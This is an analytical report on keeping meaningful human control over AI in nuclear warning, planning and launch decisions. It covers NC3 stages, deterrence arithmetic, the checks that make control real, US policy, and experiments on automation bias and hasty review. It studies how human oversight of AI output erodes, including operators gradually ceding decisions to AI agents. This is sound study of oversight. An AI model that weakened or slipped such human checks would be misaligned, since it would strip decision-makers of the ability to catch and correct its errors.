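# Human control of automated military and strategic decisions, and how to make it credible to rivals

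## Where machines enter strategic decisions

Militaries have used computers to watch for nuclear attack since the 1950s. They are now bringing artificial intelligence (AI), much of it software that learns patterns from data, into warning, planning and targeting, while nuclear-armed governments promise that people will keep control of the gravest choices. These are strategic decisions, which could start, widen or end a war between major powers. The most serious is the decision to use a nuclear weapon, which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan 2025) describes as the end of a long process that runs through many interdependent systems. Leaders may have days or weeks to decide, or only minutes if they mean to launch before incoming missiles land.

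Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people and systems that warn of attack, support decisions about using nuclear weapons and transmit the orders. It includes infrared warning satellites and the military aide who follows the US president with a briefcase of war plans. Its boundaries are hard to define. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to Shanahan, and far more conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could. States also define the term differently. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in China it refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, whereas the American definition covers the whole infrastructure, from situational awareness to force management. Much of the public detail concerns the United States, and other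 states may organize NC3 quite differently.

Delegation means giving a machine a step in a decision that a person used to perform. An early example is SAGE, the air-defence network that the United States began building in the early 1950s, whose computers turned radar data into aircraft tracks and guidance for interceptors. A decision-support system is software that analyses, ranks or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to speed up the detection of objects in surveillance data, is an example. The two ideas overlap, because software that supports a decision may have taken over the step of looking at the evidence.

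### From launch to order

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, gives the fullest public step-by-step account of the American process. Its hypothetical scenario is a large first strike during a crisis between NATO and Russia.

Detection comes first, and machines already do much of it. Infrared satellites would probably give the first indication of a missile attack, and radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain would track the objects in flight. The early radars filtered cluttered returns automatically, and by the 1970s satellites could automatically distinguish missile plumes from the background. The main safeguard against error is the requirement that a warning be based on more than one independent source, so that a fault in a single sensor is not mistaken for an attack.

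AI could help filter false alarms out of missile-warning data. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that in 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to work out whether it is likely to be a missile. Other proposals would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with known signatures, or search sensor readings for signs of a failing instrument, since technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. But a filter strict enough to remove every false alarm risks removing a real attack as well, and Su and colleagues note that the fear of missing a stealthy strike may push states towards wider automation. The Pentagon keeps its rules for certifying nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems secret,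 so outsiders cannot check what standard such software would have to meet. Hays adds that newer satellite networks, which are partly commercial and not certified for nuclear use, are being deployed before it is settled how far to trust their data.

Someone then has to assess what the sensors have detected. There may be 15 to 30 minutes in an intercontinental attack, but only a few if the attack is hypersonic, regional or submarine-launched. Officials and commanders confer over secure lines in a scripted sequence. An initial conference examines the warning data, a missile attack conference coordinates the response as evidence of a launch grows stronger, and an execution conference oversees sending the orders. Human operators still interpret the data at this stage, and the proposed role for AI is to combine it. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon technology office, has announced plans for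 a system that would bring together satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

Hays argues in favour that clearer warning data would leave time for longer conferences among more people. That holds only if commanders use the saved minutes to deliberate instead of planning for a faster response. Clearer data also would not settle the harder question of whether a launch is a genuine threat. The answer depends on the political and military context, which Agahi thinks AI systems may lack, and there have been very few nuclear crises from which a model could learn it.

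AI also reaches this stage less visibly, through intelligence reports, conventional sensors and planning tools outside NC3. These all shape what leaders believe, and Shanahan worries that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI contributed to them. A case from the spring of 2026 seems to fit. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* cites the US Department of War for the claim that an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged a Chinese vessel as carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and that US forces nearly boarded it. The outlet is partisan, and the article relies largely on an interview with a seller of competing military AI, so the details may be unreliable. If the account is right, an analyst's use of a chatbot nearly caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers, even though the chatbot was not part of any nuclear system.

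The next step is preparing strike options. US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, keeps a library of pre-planned strikes and can adapt them to a crisis, for instance as a limited attack or a signal of resolve. Public accounts give little idea of how much of this work software does now. Proposed uses of AI are ambitious and include modeling paths of escalation, simulating an adversary's reactions and finding options that planners had overlooked, much like a wargame in near real time. Hays sees promise here, but places crisis decision support in his highest class of risk when people under time pressure treat its recommendations as authoritative. Even a president who chooses freely from a list depends on the people or software that drew it up. The United States also deliberately leaves unclear whether it would mainly retaliate on confirmed warning, after the first detonations,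 or after riding out the whole attack. This is a large gap in public knowledge about human control, because the answer determines how long anyone has to question a machine's output.

The president alone makes the decision, proving his identity with codes from a card and selecting an option. No machine makes this decision. In Hays's reading, most analysts want AI kept out of it, and several governments have pledged to keep it out. If the command centres on the ground fail, a senior officer aboard an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations, under procedures for passing on authority that remain secret.

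Once the president has decided, the Pentagon's command centre turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted code. It goes out simultaneously by satellite, by radio and through aircraft whose long trailing antennas can reach submerged submarines. AI tools might detect jamming or a cyberattack and reroute the message faster than operators could. Hays rates automatic rerouting as a medium risk where it inadvertently bypasses a key point in the chain of decision, although it seems the most harmless of the proposals because it helps carry out a choice that a person has made.

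Human checks deliberately slow execution more than any other stage. Crews compare the message with sealed codes. Two people must confirm and act independently, and no single person holds enough information to finish arming a weapon. Most American nuclear weapons have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that stay shut until the right code arrives. The locks' designers meant them to slow the process. AI could help to spot a forged or abnormal command, but software built for speed could also remove the delay that gives the locks part of their value. How the modern locks work is not public. Some mistakes at this stage cannot be undone, because commanders can recall a bomber but cannot disable an intercontinental missile in flight.

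Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. This seems to conflict with a statement to the Senate six months earlier by General Anthony Cotton, then commander of Strategic Command. Cotton, whom Hays quotes, said that his command would use AI to speed up human decision-making and that he saw opportunities to adopt it into the architecture of nuclear systems. Part of the disagreement may come from the word "directly". In both accounts, the proposals mostly concern the stages before the president's choice, where AI would shape it, and the stages after, where AI would carry it out.

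### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for human control describes where a person stands in relation to an automated process, or "loop". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the main definition to a Pentagon policy of 2012. A human is in the loop when the system cannot act until a person selects or authorises the action. An American missile crew is in the loop because the missile stays in its silo until the crew acts. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself but a person can stop it. For example, a warship's close-in defensive gun in automatic mode tracks and fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off. A human is out of the loop when the system acts by itself and nobody can stop it. A nuclear example would be a computer that launched missiles based on sensor data, with no human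 veto. No state has acknowledged having such a system, though the Soviet Perimeter system partly automated retaliation in case the leadership was killed.

These labels fit single steps much better than whole systems. Suppose software discards 1,000 radar tracks as debris and passes one to an operator, who reports it up the chain to a president, who decides whether to launch. The president is in the loop for the launch, but if no one reviews the 1,000 discarded tracks, the human is out of the loop for those. A government could truthfully say this arrangement has a human in the loop even though a machine does most of the sorting. The Association finds that nuclear-armed states broadly but loosely agree on keeping a human in the loop for nuclear use, but have no agreed definitions or limits for AI in the operations around it.

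### Crisis stability and two kinds of credibility

These arrangements matter to a rival because they affect crisis stability, a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that it must. AI can weaken this stability even if no one automates a launch. Shanahan gives the example of a state whose AI-enhanced sensors can reliably find an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers. The opponent, no longer confident that these weapons would survive a first strike, then has a reason to fire early or, as Su and colleagues warn, to adopt a launch-on-warning posture. Conventional forces can add to the instability. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of non-nuclear command and control for the British Foreign Office, judges current trends potentially destabilising on balance, partly because faster and more connected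 systems can raise the risk of miscalculation in a crisis.

Stability also depends on whether each side finds the other's threats and assurances credible. A threat is credible if the rival believes an attack will bring retaliation, and an assurance is credible if the rival believes it won't be struck as long as it holds back. American nuclear practice has a rule for each, together called "always/never". Positive control means the weapons can always be used exactly as ordered, which supports the threat. Negative control means they can never be used without the president's authorisation, which supports the assurance.

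A little arithmetic shows how the two can pull apart. Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the chance that it suffers a nuclear strike if it attacks, and *q* its estimate of that chance if it does not. Let *L* be its loss from such a strike and *G* its gain from attacking. Holding back is the better choice when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *G*.

The threat depends on *p*, the rival's estimate of the chance of retaliation if it attacks, and the assurance depends on *q*, its estimate of the chance of being struck if it doesn't. Deterrence needs a gap between them. Replacing the president with a machine that launches whenever its sensors register an attack, and that nobody can stop, raises both. *p* rises because the rival can no longer hope that a leader will hesitate, and *q* rises because nobody can stop the machine from acting on a false alarm. If the rival already thought retaliation nearly certain,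 *p* has little room to grow, and almost any rise in *q* narrows the gap. A state that fears the destruction of its leadership before it can respond starts from a much lower *p*, so the machine can look attractive to it. Comparing *p* and *q* understates the danger, though, because a rival that expects to be hit by mistake has a third option, which is to try to destroy the machine first.

Some uses of AI avoid this trade-off. A better filter for false alarms can lower *q* without changing *p*, provided that it does not discard warnings of real attacks, and sturdier communications can raise *p* without making an accident more likely. The effect depends on which step the machine takes over and whether a person can still reverse the result. A rival also has to estimate *p* and *q*, and may get them wrong. Shanahan thinks that the perception of reduced human oversight could be destabilising,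 whether or not it is accurate.

The first question is what human control requires. People who speak of meaningful human control usually mean that a person has the time, information, understanding and authority to change the outcome, and someone can authorise a launch while lacking any of these. The second is how delegation to machines affects a crisis, when each side must guess how the other's machines will respond and how quickly. The third is what a state could show a rival as evidence of control. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, whose proposals appear in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, wants Washington and Beijing to agree on a definition of human control, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. Even with a shared definition, each government would have to take the other's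 word for what happens inside its command system. Certification rules, fallback procedures and weapon locks might provide proof, but the United States keeps them secret.

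## What meaningful human control requires

Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports with high confidence that a missile attack has begun. A warning officer reads the report and passes it to the president, who has minutes to decide whether to launch. By the usual definition a human is in the loop, because only the president can order a launch. But if the report is wrong, meaningful control depends on whether the officer and the president could discover the error and act on it in time. The main accounts of human control differ on what that requires.

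In November 1979, a training tape got into an operational American warning computer and caused a false alarm. Because a realistic tape contains the same sensor data as a real attack, an AI that had only those data would almost certainly have judged the attack real, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review. Someone had to look beyond the sensors to recognize the false alarm. The article also describes a warning chain with no people in it, which ends in a confident recommendation to a national leader. The leader would count as a human in the loop but would have only the machine's output on which to base a decision.

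### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the most developed philosophical account of what meaningful human control requires in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first describe how a person can be present without being in control. The person may influence one part of a process but not the more important parts, may lack information or options, or may misjudge what the machine can do. To explain what is missing, they draw on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia stops them from going outside to rescue a neighbour fails the first test, because they see the reason to act but cannot follow it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which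 people act, and derive two necessary conditions for controlling it.

They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. For the facts they adapt Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what a person would believe if things were otherwise. Applied to the warning system, it gives two tests:

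- If no attack were under way, the system would not report one.
- If an attack were under way, the system would report it.

Both have to hold across a wide range of situations, including ones the designers never tested. One image classifier was very successful at telling wolves from huskies, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A warning system could make the same kind of mistake. Nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so its developers would have to train it partly on simulations, and it might learn to recognise some feature of the simulations instead of an attack.

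The condition requires the system to respond to human reasons as well as track the facts. If the president has a reason to wait, such as a message from the other side's leader, the system has to accommodate it. Software that ranks strike options by speed and leaves out waiting would not meet this condition, even if it read the radar perfectly.

The condition is loose because the reasons can belong to any relevant person in the chain, including designers and policy-makers. A system could count as under human control while ignoring the officer, so long as it followed the planners who set its rules. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and also that a controlled system may serve bad goals. The condition seems too permissive for a nuclear decision. Planners can't foresee every crisis, and their control is of little use to a president who has just learned something they did not know.

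The second condition, tracing, concerns who understands the system. It requires that a system's actions be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" in at least one person who designs or interacts with it, according to the formal wording quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians and decision-support software. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver too drunk to control the car is still responsible for a crash because the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to cases involving several people and machines. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system has a duty to check beforehand that it will let him do what he ought to do, and the designers have a duty to make such checks possible. If he could not have known of a fault, responsibility may pass to the engineers or inspectors.

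In the warning case, this means that much of the work has to be done in peacetime. A president who first learns during an attack how the software can fail has no time to absorb it, so he or people he trusts must find out beforehand. The tracing condition fails if the engineers understand the model but not how commanders use its reports, while the commanders know the procedures but not the model. Even when the condition is met, it may only establish who was responsible for a mistaken launch, because an engineer's sound understanding does not help an officer who cannot reach the engineer.

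### The American standard

American policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead of "meaningful human control." The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, requires designers of weapons with autonomous functions to allow commanders and operators to exercise that judgment. The controls must show trained operators which actions they must take and which the system will take, and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or prompt operators for further input. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, with exemptions for some systems, such as supervised ones that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks.

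The directive does not clearly cover the software that informs the officer and the president. It excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which seems to include software that interprets sensor data or recommends a response. The officer's missile could therefore be subject to the directive's rules while the software that recommends firing it is not. In a separate pledge, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's nuclear decisions, but that pledge does not include the directive's rules on testing and design.

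The directive's text appears not to have changed in 2025 or 2026, but the policy around it is changing. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved an unpublished revision of its targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reviewed. The doctrine envisages a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to the Bloomberg story, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This shift would move humans from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

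On 8 June, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president was directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum from early June, probably the same order, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. In late July, Just Security was still calling for the Pentagon's definitions to be updated. The deadline passed in early September, with no clear public sign of a new directive since.

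Congress may put the existing phrase into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would require personnel to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. The act was not final in early October, when the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described another provision of the draft as still uncertain.

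### Extending control to software that only advises

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) address the gap that the directive leaves, arguing that decision-support systems also need meaningful human control, even though a person can formally reject any recommendation. In their view, the human's most important job is to act as a fail-safe, catching errors that the system cannot catch itself. A person who lacks the means to do this provides only the appearance of control.

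Three features of machine learning make it hard for an officer to judge a warning. First, accuracy figures describe a system's record over many cases, so they cannot establish that a particular report is right. A system that checked its sensors once a minute and gave a false alarm once in a million checks would still raise one about every two years. Second, machine-learning systems can make errors that no human observer would make, and an adversary could deliberately provoke some of them. Third, the officer may be unable to see why the system reached its conclusion, so checking takes longer when time is short.

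Time is inherently short in nuclear warning because a missile's flight sets the deadline. Amoroso and colleagues contrast this with a shortage that commanders create. Their example is Israel's alleged use of AI to generate bombing targets in Gaza, as described by anonymous military sources in +972 Magazine. According to those sources, target production rose from 50 a year to 100 a day, and reviewers felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. If these accounts are accurate, no physical deadline required such haste. A warning centre could face both shortages if its exercises rewarded officers for quick confirmation.

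Amoroso and colleagues adapt their proposed standard from a 2021 position of the International Committee of the Red Cross on autonomous weapons. Decision-makers must be able to assess whether the system's picture of the situation is accurate, form considered judgments about its recommendations, estimate the real effects of acting on them, and filter its advice. The officer would mostly need the first ability and the president the others. To that end, they call for clear responsibilities, training in the system's weaknesses, and interfaces that slow people down at high-stakes decisions. Slowing people down is easier in Gaza than during a missile warning, when adding a minute to one step leaves less time for the others.

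### Measuring whether the check works

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose judging a nuclear command system by its risk of accidental launch. They take the idea from civil nuclear power, where American regulators once relied mainly on prescribing safety features and later began to set measurable outcomes. By 1986 the regulators had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. Saltini and Pan suggest a similar goal for nuclear command, such as keeping the risk of accidental launch below 1 in 10 million a year. They argue that a promise to keep a human in the loop gives no assurance that the risk is anywhere near that low.

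Their method is an event tree, which follows an initial fault through each safeguard that might stop it. For the warning case, let *f* be the number of times a year that the AI produces false evidence of an attack. Let *a* be the chance that backup systems miss the error, *b* the chance that the officer then misses it, and *c* the chance that the president then orders a launch. The expected number of accidental launches a year from this fault is

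*f* × *a* × *b* × *c*.

In an invented example, a false report arrives once every ten years on average (*f* = 0.1) and each of the three safeguards has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, so the risk that all three fail on a false report is 1 in 10 million a year. If the officer and the president see only the AI's own assessment, and each has an even chance of accepting it as a result, the risk rises to 1 in 4,000 a year. That is 2,500 times higher, even though the same people are still in the loop.

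The calculation shows why a person's presence is a poor measure of control, but it would be very hard to do with real numbers. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these techniques handle human and organisational failures badly, and that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. Their approach also leaves out the philosophical account's requirement that a person be answerable for a nuclear launch, so a fully automatic system with a low enough accident rate would meet the numerical goal. Saltini and Pan do not propose such a system, and they want Washington and Beijing to build on their existing commitment to human control, but anyone who accepts that requirement needs a condition beyond the numerical goal.

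### A checklist

Together these accounts suggest six conditions that the officer and the president would need.

| Condition | What it requires | What its absence looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough minutes to question the assessment after it arrives | The president receives a recommendation when only approval or rejection is still possible |
| Independent information | Evidence that did not pass through the same software | A second display repeats the first system's conclusion, and the officer counts it as confirmation |
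| Understanding | Knowledge of how the system fails and what its confidence figure measures | The officer reads "97 per cent" and cannot explain what happens in the other 3 |
| Authority to refuse | Power to reject the output without punishment | A wrong refusal would end the officer's career, while a wrong approval would be the software's fault |
| A safe default | No strike if people disagree, fail to answer or lose contact | Preparations continue unless someone objects |
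| Accountability | Named people who answer for the design, the approval and the decision, with records to check | Developers blame operators, operators blame developers, and nobody knows which version was running |

Meeting one condition does not make up for lacking another. An officer with ten minutes but no independent information can only reread the same report, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes rereading even less useful. Independent information may also be the easiest condition to lose without noticing. Two sensors of different kinds provide separate evidence, but if the same AI filters both, one fault in the AI can make them falsely agree. The earlier American rule that a warning must rest on more than one source would then give much less protection than it seems to.

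Authority to refuse a model's recommendation requires more than formal rank. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026), a conceptual preprint with no experiments, proposes that staff should be able to override a model without disrupting the rest of the work, and that doubtful cases should go automatically to a higher level of review. Anyone who refuses also needs a workable alternative. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires enough capacity to deal with obstacles. A president who doubts a warning of attack but can only strike immediately or lose his missiles lacks that capacity. He would have more control if he could disperse bombers or wait for data from another radar.

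The safe default is the most contentious item for nuclear weapons. For a drone, stopping is usually the cautious choice, and Directive 3000.09 requires something close to it. For a nuclear deterrent, stopping puts "never" (no unauthorized launch) ahead of "always" (a launch whenever one is ordered), and some governments may think their forces should fire if their leaders fall silent. The checklist requires restraint, and states that reject this default will have to ensure retaliation by other means, such as survivable forces and a clear human succession.

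Accountability can do little once missiles have landed, so it matters mostly for how it affects people beforehand, such as when a general has to sign for a system's limits. The law gives less help than one might expect. Amoroso and colleagues note that lawyers have barely explored "putative" self-defence, in which a state uses force because it sincerely but wrongly believes it is under attack. An AI's false alarm could lead a state to make this mistake.

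### How many minutes are left

The time available for judgment is what remains after all the other steps. If *T* is the time from launch to impact, then for a state that wants to fire before the incoming missiles land,

judgment time = *T* − detection − assessment − briefing − execution.

Amoroso and colleagues put *T* at less than 30 minutes, and Hays gives a range of 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack. There is much less public information on the other steps, so the figures for them below are assumptions, meant only to show how the budget works.

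| Step | 30-minute flight | 15-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the launch and report it (assumed) | 2 | 2 |
| Assess the warning (assumed) | 3 | 3 |
| Reach and brief the president (assumed) | 5 | 5 |
| Send the order and launch before impact (assumed) | 5 | 5 |
| Left for judgment | 15 | 0 |

Halving the flight time leaves no time for judgment, because the other steps take as long as before. If an attack arrives in five minutes, those steps would take 10 minutes longer than the flight. Even a disciplined and well-trained president could not make a considered decision to launch on warning in that case.

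AI may not give the president more of these minutes, though that is the usual argument for it. Amoroso and colleagues point out that someone has to check the software's answer, and the check may take up the time saved. If software cut the assessment from 3 minutes to 30 seconds but the check took 4 minutes, judgment time on the longer flight would fall from 15 minutes to 13 and a half. On the shorter flight, the president would have two and a half minutes without the check and none with it, so people would be most tempted to skip the check when they had the least time.

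This argument may exaggerate the loss because it counts checking separately from a leader's judgment, which partly consists of checking. Officers could also check the evidence while others contact the president, and thorough testing in peacetime could shorten the checking. But automating a step can never save more time than the step takes, which is 3 minutes here.

A state could gain far more time to decide by being willing to absorb the first detonations, because its decision would no longer have to fit within the missiles' flight time. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that a country without vulnerable missiles in silos would have no need to launch on warning, so a mistaken alarm would be less dangerous whether it came from an AI or a person. Riding out an attack requires weapons, communications and leaders that can survive it, which not every state can count on.

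### Whether the term is too vague for law

Critics object that "meaningful human control" gives lawyers and engineers too little guidance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves began from this problem, because policy-makers had no detailed theory of the term and so could not tell which rules or designs followed from it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) still describes the concept as relatively vague and contested in law. Even people who endorse the phrase disagree about its basic requirements. In the debate that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven review, one scholar holds that following NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks is enough, while others insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The first view would allow a president to approve an automatic response months ahead, while the second would forbid it.

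Alternative phrases are also vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that Directive 3000.09 never makes clear what an "appropriate" level of judgment is or who decides. It also notes that the 2023 text replaced "shall", which signals a legal duty, with "will", though a Pentagon official attributed this to the department's style guide. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Russia officially rejects the term "meaningful human control". Vagueness could also harm operators. Criminal responsibility usually depends on knowledge, intention and opportunity, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming an operator who lacked real control would be unfair and hard to sustain in court.

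*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that words like "meaningful" and "appropriate", even when undefined, at least direct attention to what the humans are supposed to do, which "in the loop" does not. The law of armed conflict also relies on an open standard when it forbids disproportionate harm to civilians without giving a formula for it. But such standards become clearer as courts and militaries apply them to known cases, and nuclear command has few cases and much secrecy. The comparison with law therefore works better for conventional targeting than for the president's decision about using nuclear weapons.

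A stronger reply is to replace the phrase with conditions that people can apply. Tracking and tracing partly do this, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that they leave room for disagreement about which reasons are relevant. Amoroso and colleagues want states to write more practical requirements into a treaty or, failing that, into military manuals.

Some items on the checklist would be fairly easy to write into a legal text. A rule could require two warning sources that share no software, or state that a recommendation lapses if no one answers it. A minimum time for deliberation would be harder to include, because it would rule out launch on warning in the fastest attacks, and some governments would refuse it for that reason. Understanding and the freedom to refuse would be harder still, because they depend on training and on how commanders treat an officer who says the machine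 is wrong.

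## How human review of machine output fails

A warning officer can approve a false alarm despite having time, a second source of data and full authority to refuse, which are all on the checklist for meaningful control. How much this matters depends partly on what share of alarms are false. Because nuclear attacks are so rare, most alarms may be false even if the warning system is very accurate.

Suppose the chance of an attack in any given period is 1 in 10,000. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and it raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the periods without one. These figures are only illustrative. Over 10 million such periods there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990, and it would also raise 9,999 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

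990 ÷ (990 + 9,999) ≈ 9%.

An officer who knows only that the system catches 99 per cent of attacks could easily treat an alarm as near proof of an attack, although ten out of eleven alarms are false. The table below shows the effect of careless review in this example. In every case reviewers approve all real alarms, and only the share of false alarms they accept changes.

| | Reviewers accept 10% of false alarms | Reviewers accept 60% of false alarms |
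|---|---|---|
| False alarms they see | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| False alarms they approve | about 1,000 | about 6,000 |
| Real alarms they approve | 990 | 990 |
| Chance that an approved alarm is real | 50% | 14% |

False approvals rise sixfold even though the sensors and software are the same. General suspicion would not solve the problem, because a reviewer who dismissed every alarm would be right ten times in eleven but miss every attack.

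### What the experiments measured

People show automation bias when they act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, where people reject a machine's output in favour of their own judgment even when the machine is more reliable.

Accepting wrong machine output and rejecting correct output have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles failed. Three people died, in part because defaulting to the automated settings was established practice. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat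 system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

For a 2024 journal article, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the AI or analyst as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

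People changed their answers after 23 per cent of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, which the study measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to people who know a little about AI overestimating what they know. Skill at the task also mattered. After AI advice, people who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every one right.

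These differences are modest, and switching is an imperfect measure of bias. Because the advice was randomly right or wrong, many switches corrected mistakes. People also switched most often when the adviser was a well-trained human, so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice.

Kahn and colleagues dealt with the first problem by separating switches to a right answer from switches to a wrong one. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which a person could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3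 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The results for algorithm aversion are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But they counted anyone who did not switch answers as rejecting correct advice. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, about as many as one would expect if every easy round with AI advice were included (236 cadets × 5 rounds × a 4 in 9 chance of AI advice ≈ 524). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed. Keeping a correct answer in those rounds is not aversion, so the true rate may be far lower.

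The finding on wrong advice is more reliable, but it comes from a setting very unlike a command post. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and a wrong answer had no consequences. The members of the public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and before chatbots were in wide use. The test also could not detect errors of omission, such as warning-centre staff missing an attack because the software had discarded the radar track.

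### Haste and habit

Neither experiment isolated the effect of time pressure. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible. Shanahan expects people to trust machines too much, especially in a crisis, when they face ambiguity and extreme stress as well as a deadline. He adds that they may not have time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence behind a recommendation.

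The best-known allegation of hasty review is a +972 Magazine report about Gaza, in which one source said they spent about 20 seconds on each AI-generated target. The Israeli military rejected this account in an April 2024 statement. It denied using AI to identify militants, described the system, Lavender, as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they attribute the use of Lavender's output to the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept.

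The sources are anonymous and the military was defending its own conduct, so the 20-second figure is unproven. The two explanations call for different remedies. More time might have helped rushed reviewers catch mistakes, but if commanders had chosen to accept a high risk of error, a careful reviewer who followed their rules would still have approved many of the same targets. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about military procedures in general, that if people are under standing orders to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the error comes from the organisation rather than the operator's psychology.

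Review can also get worse because the machine is usually right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from interviews with 14 experts on AI, security and open-source intelligence. In their account, as AI agents prove useful, operators review their work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate.

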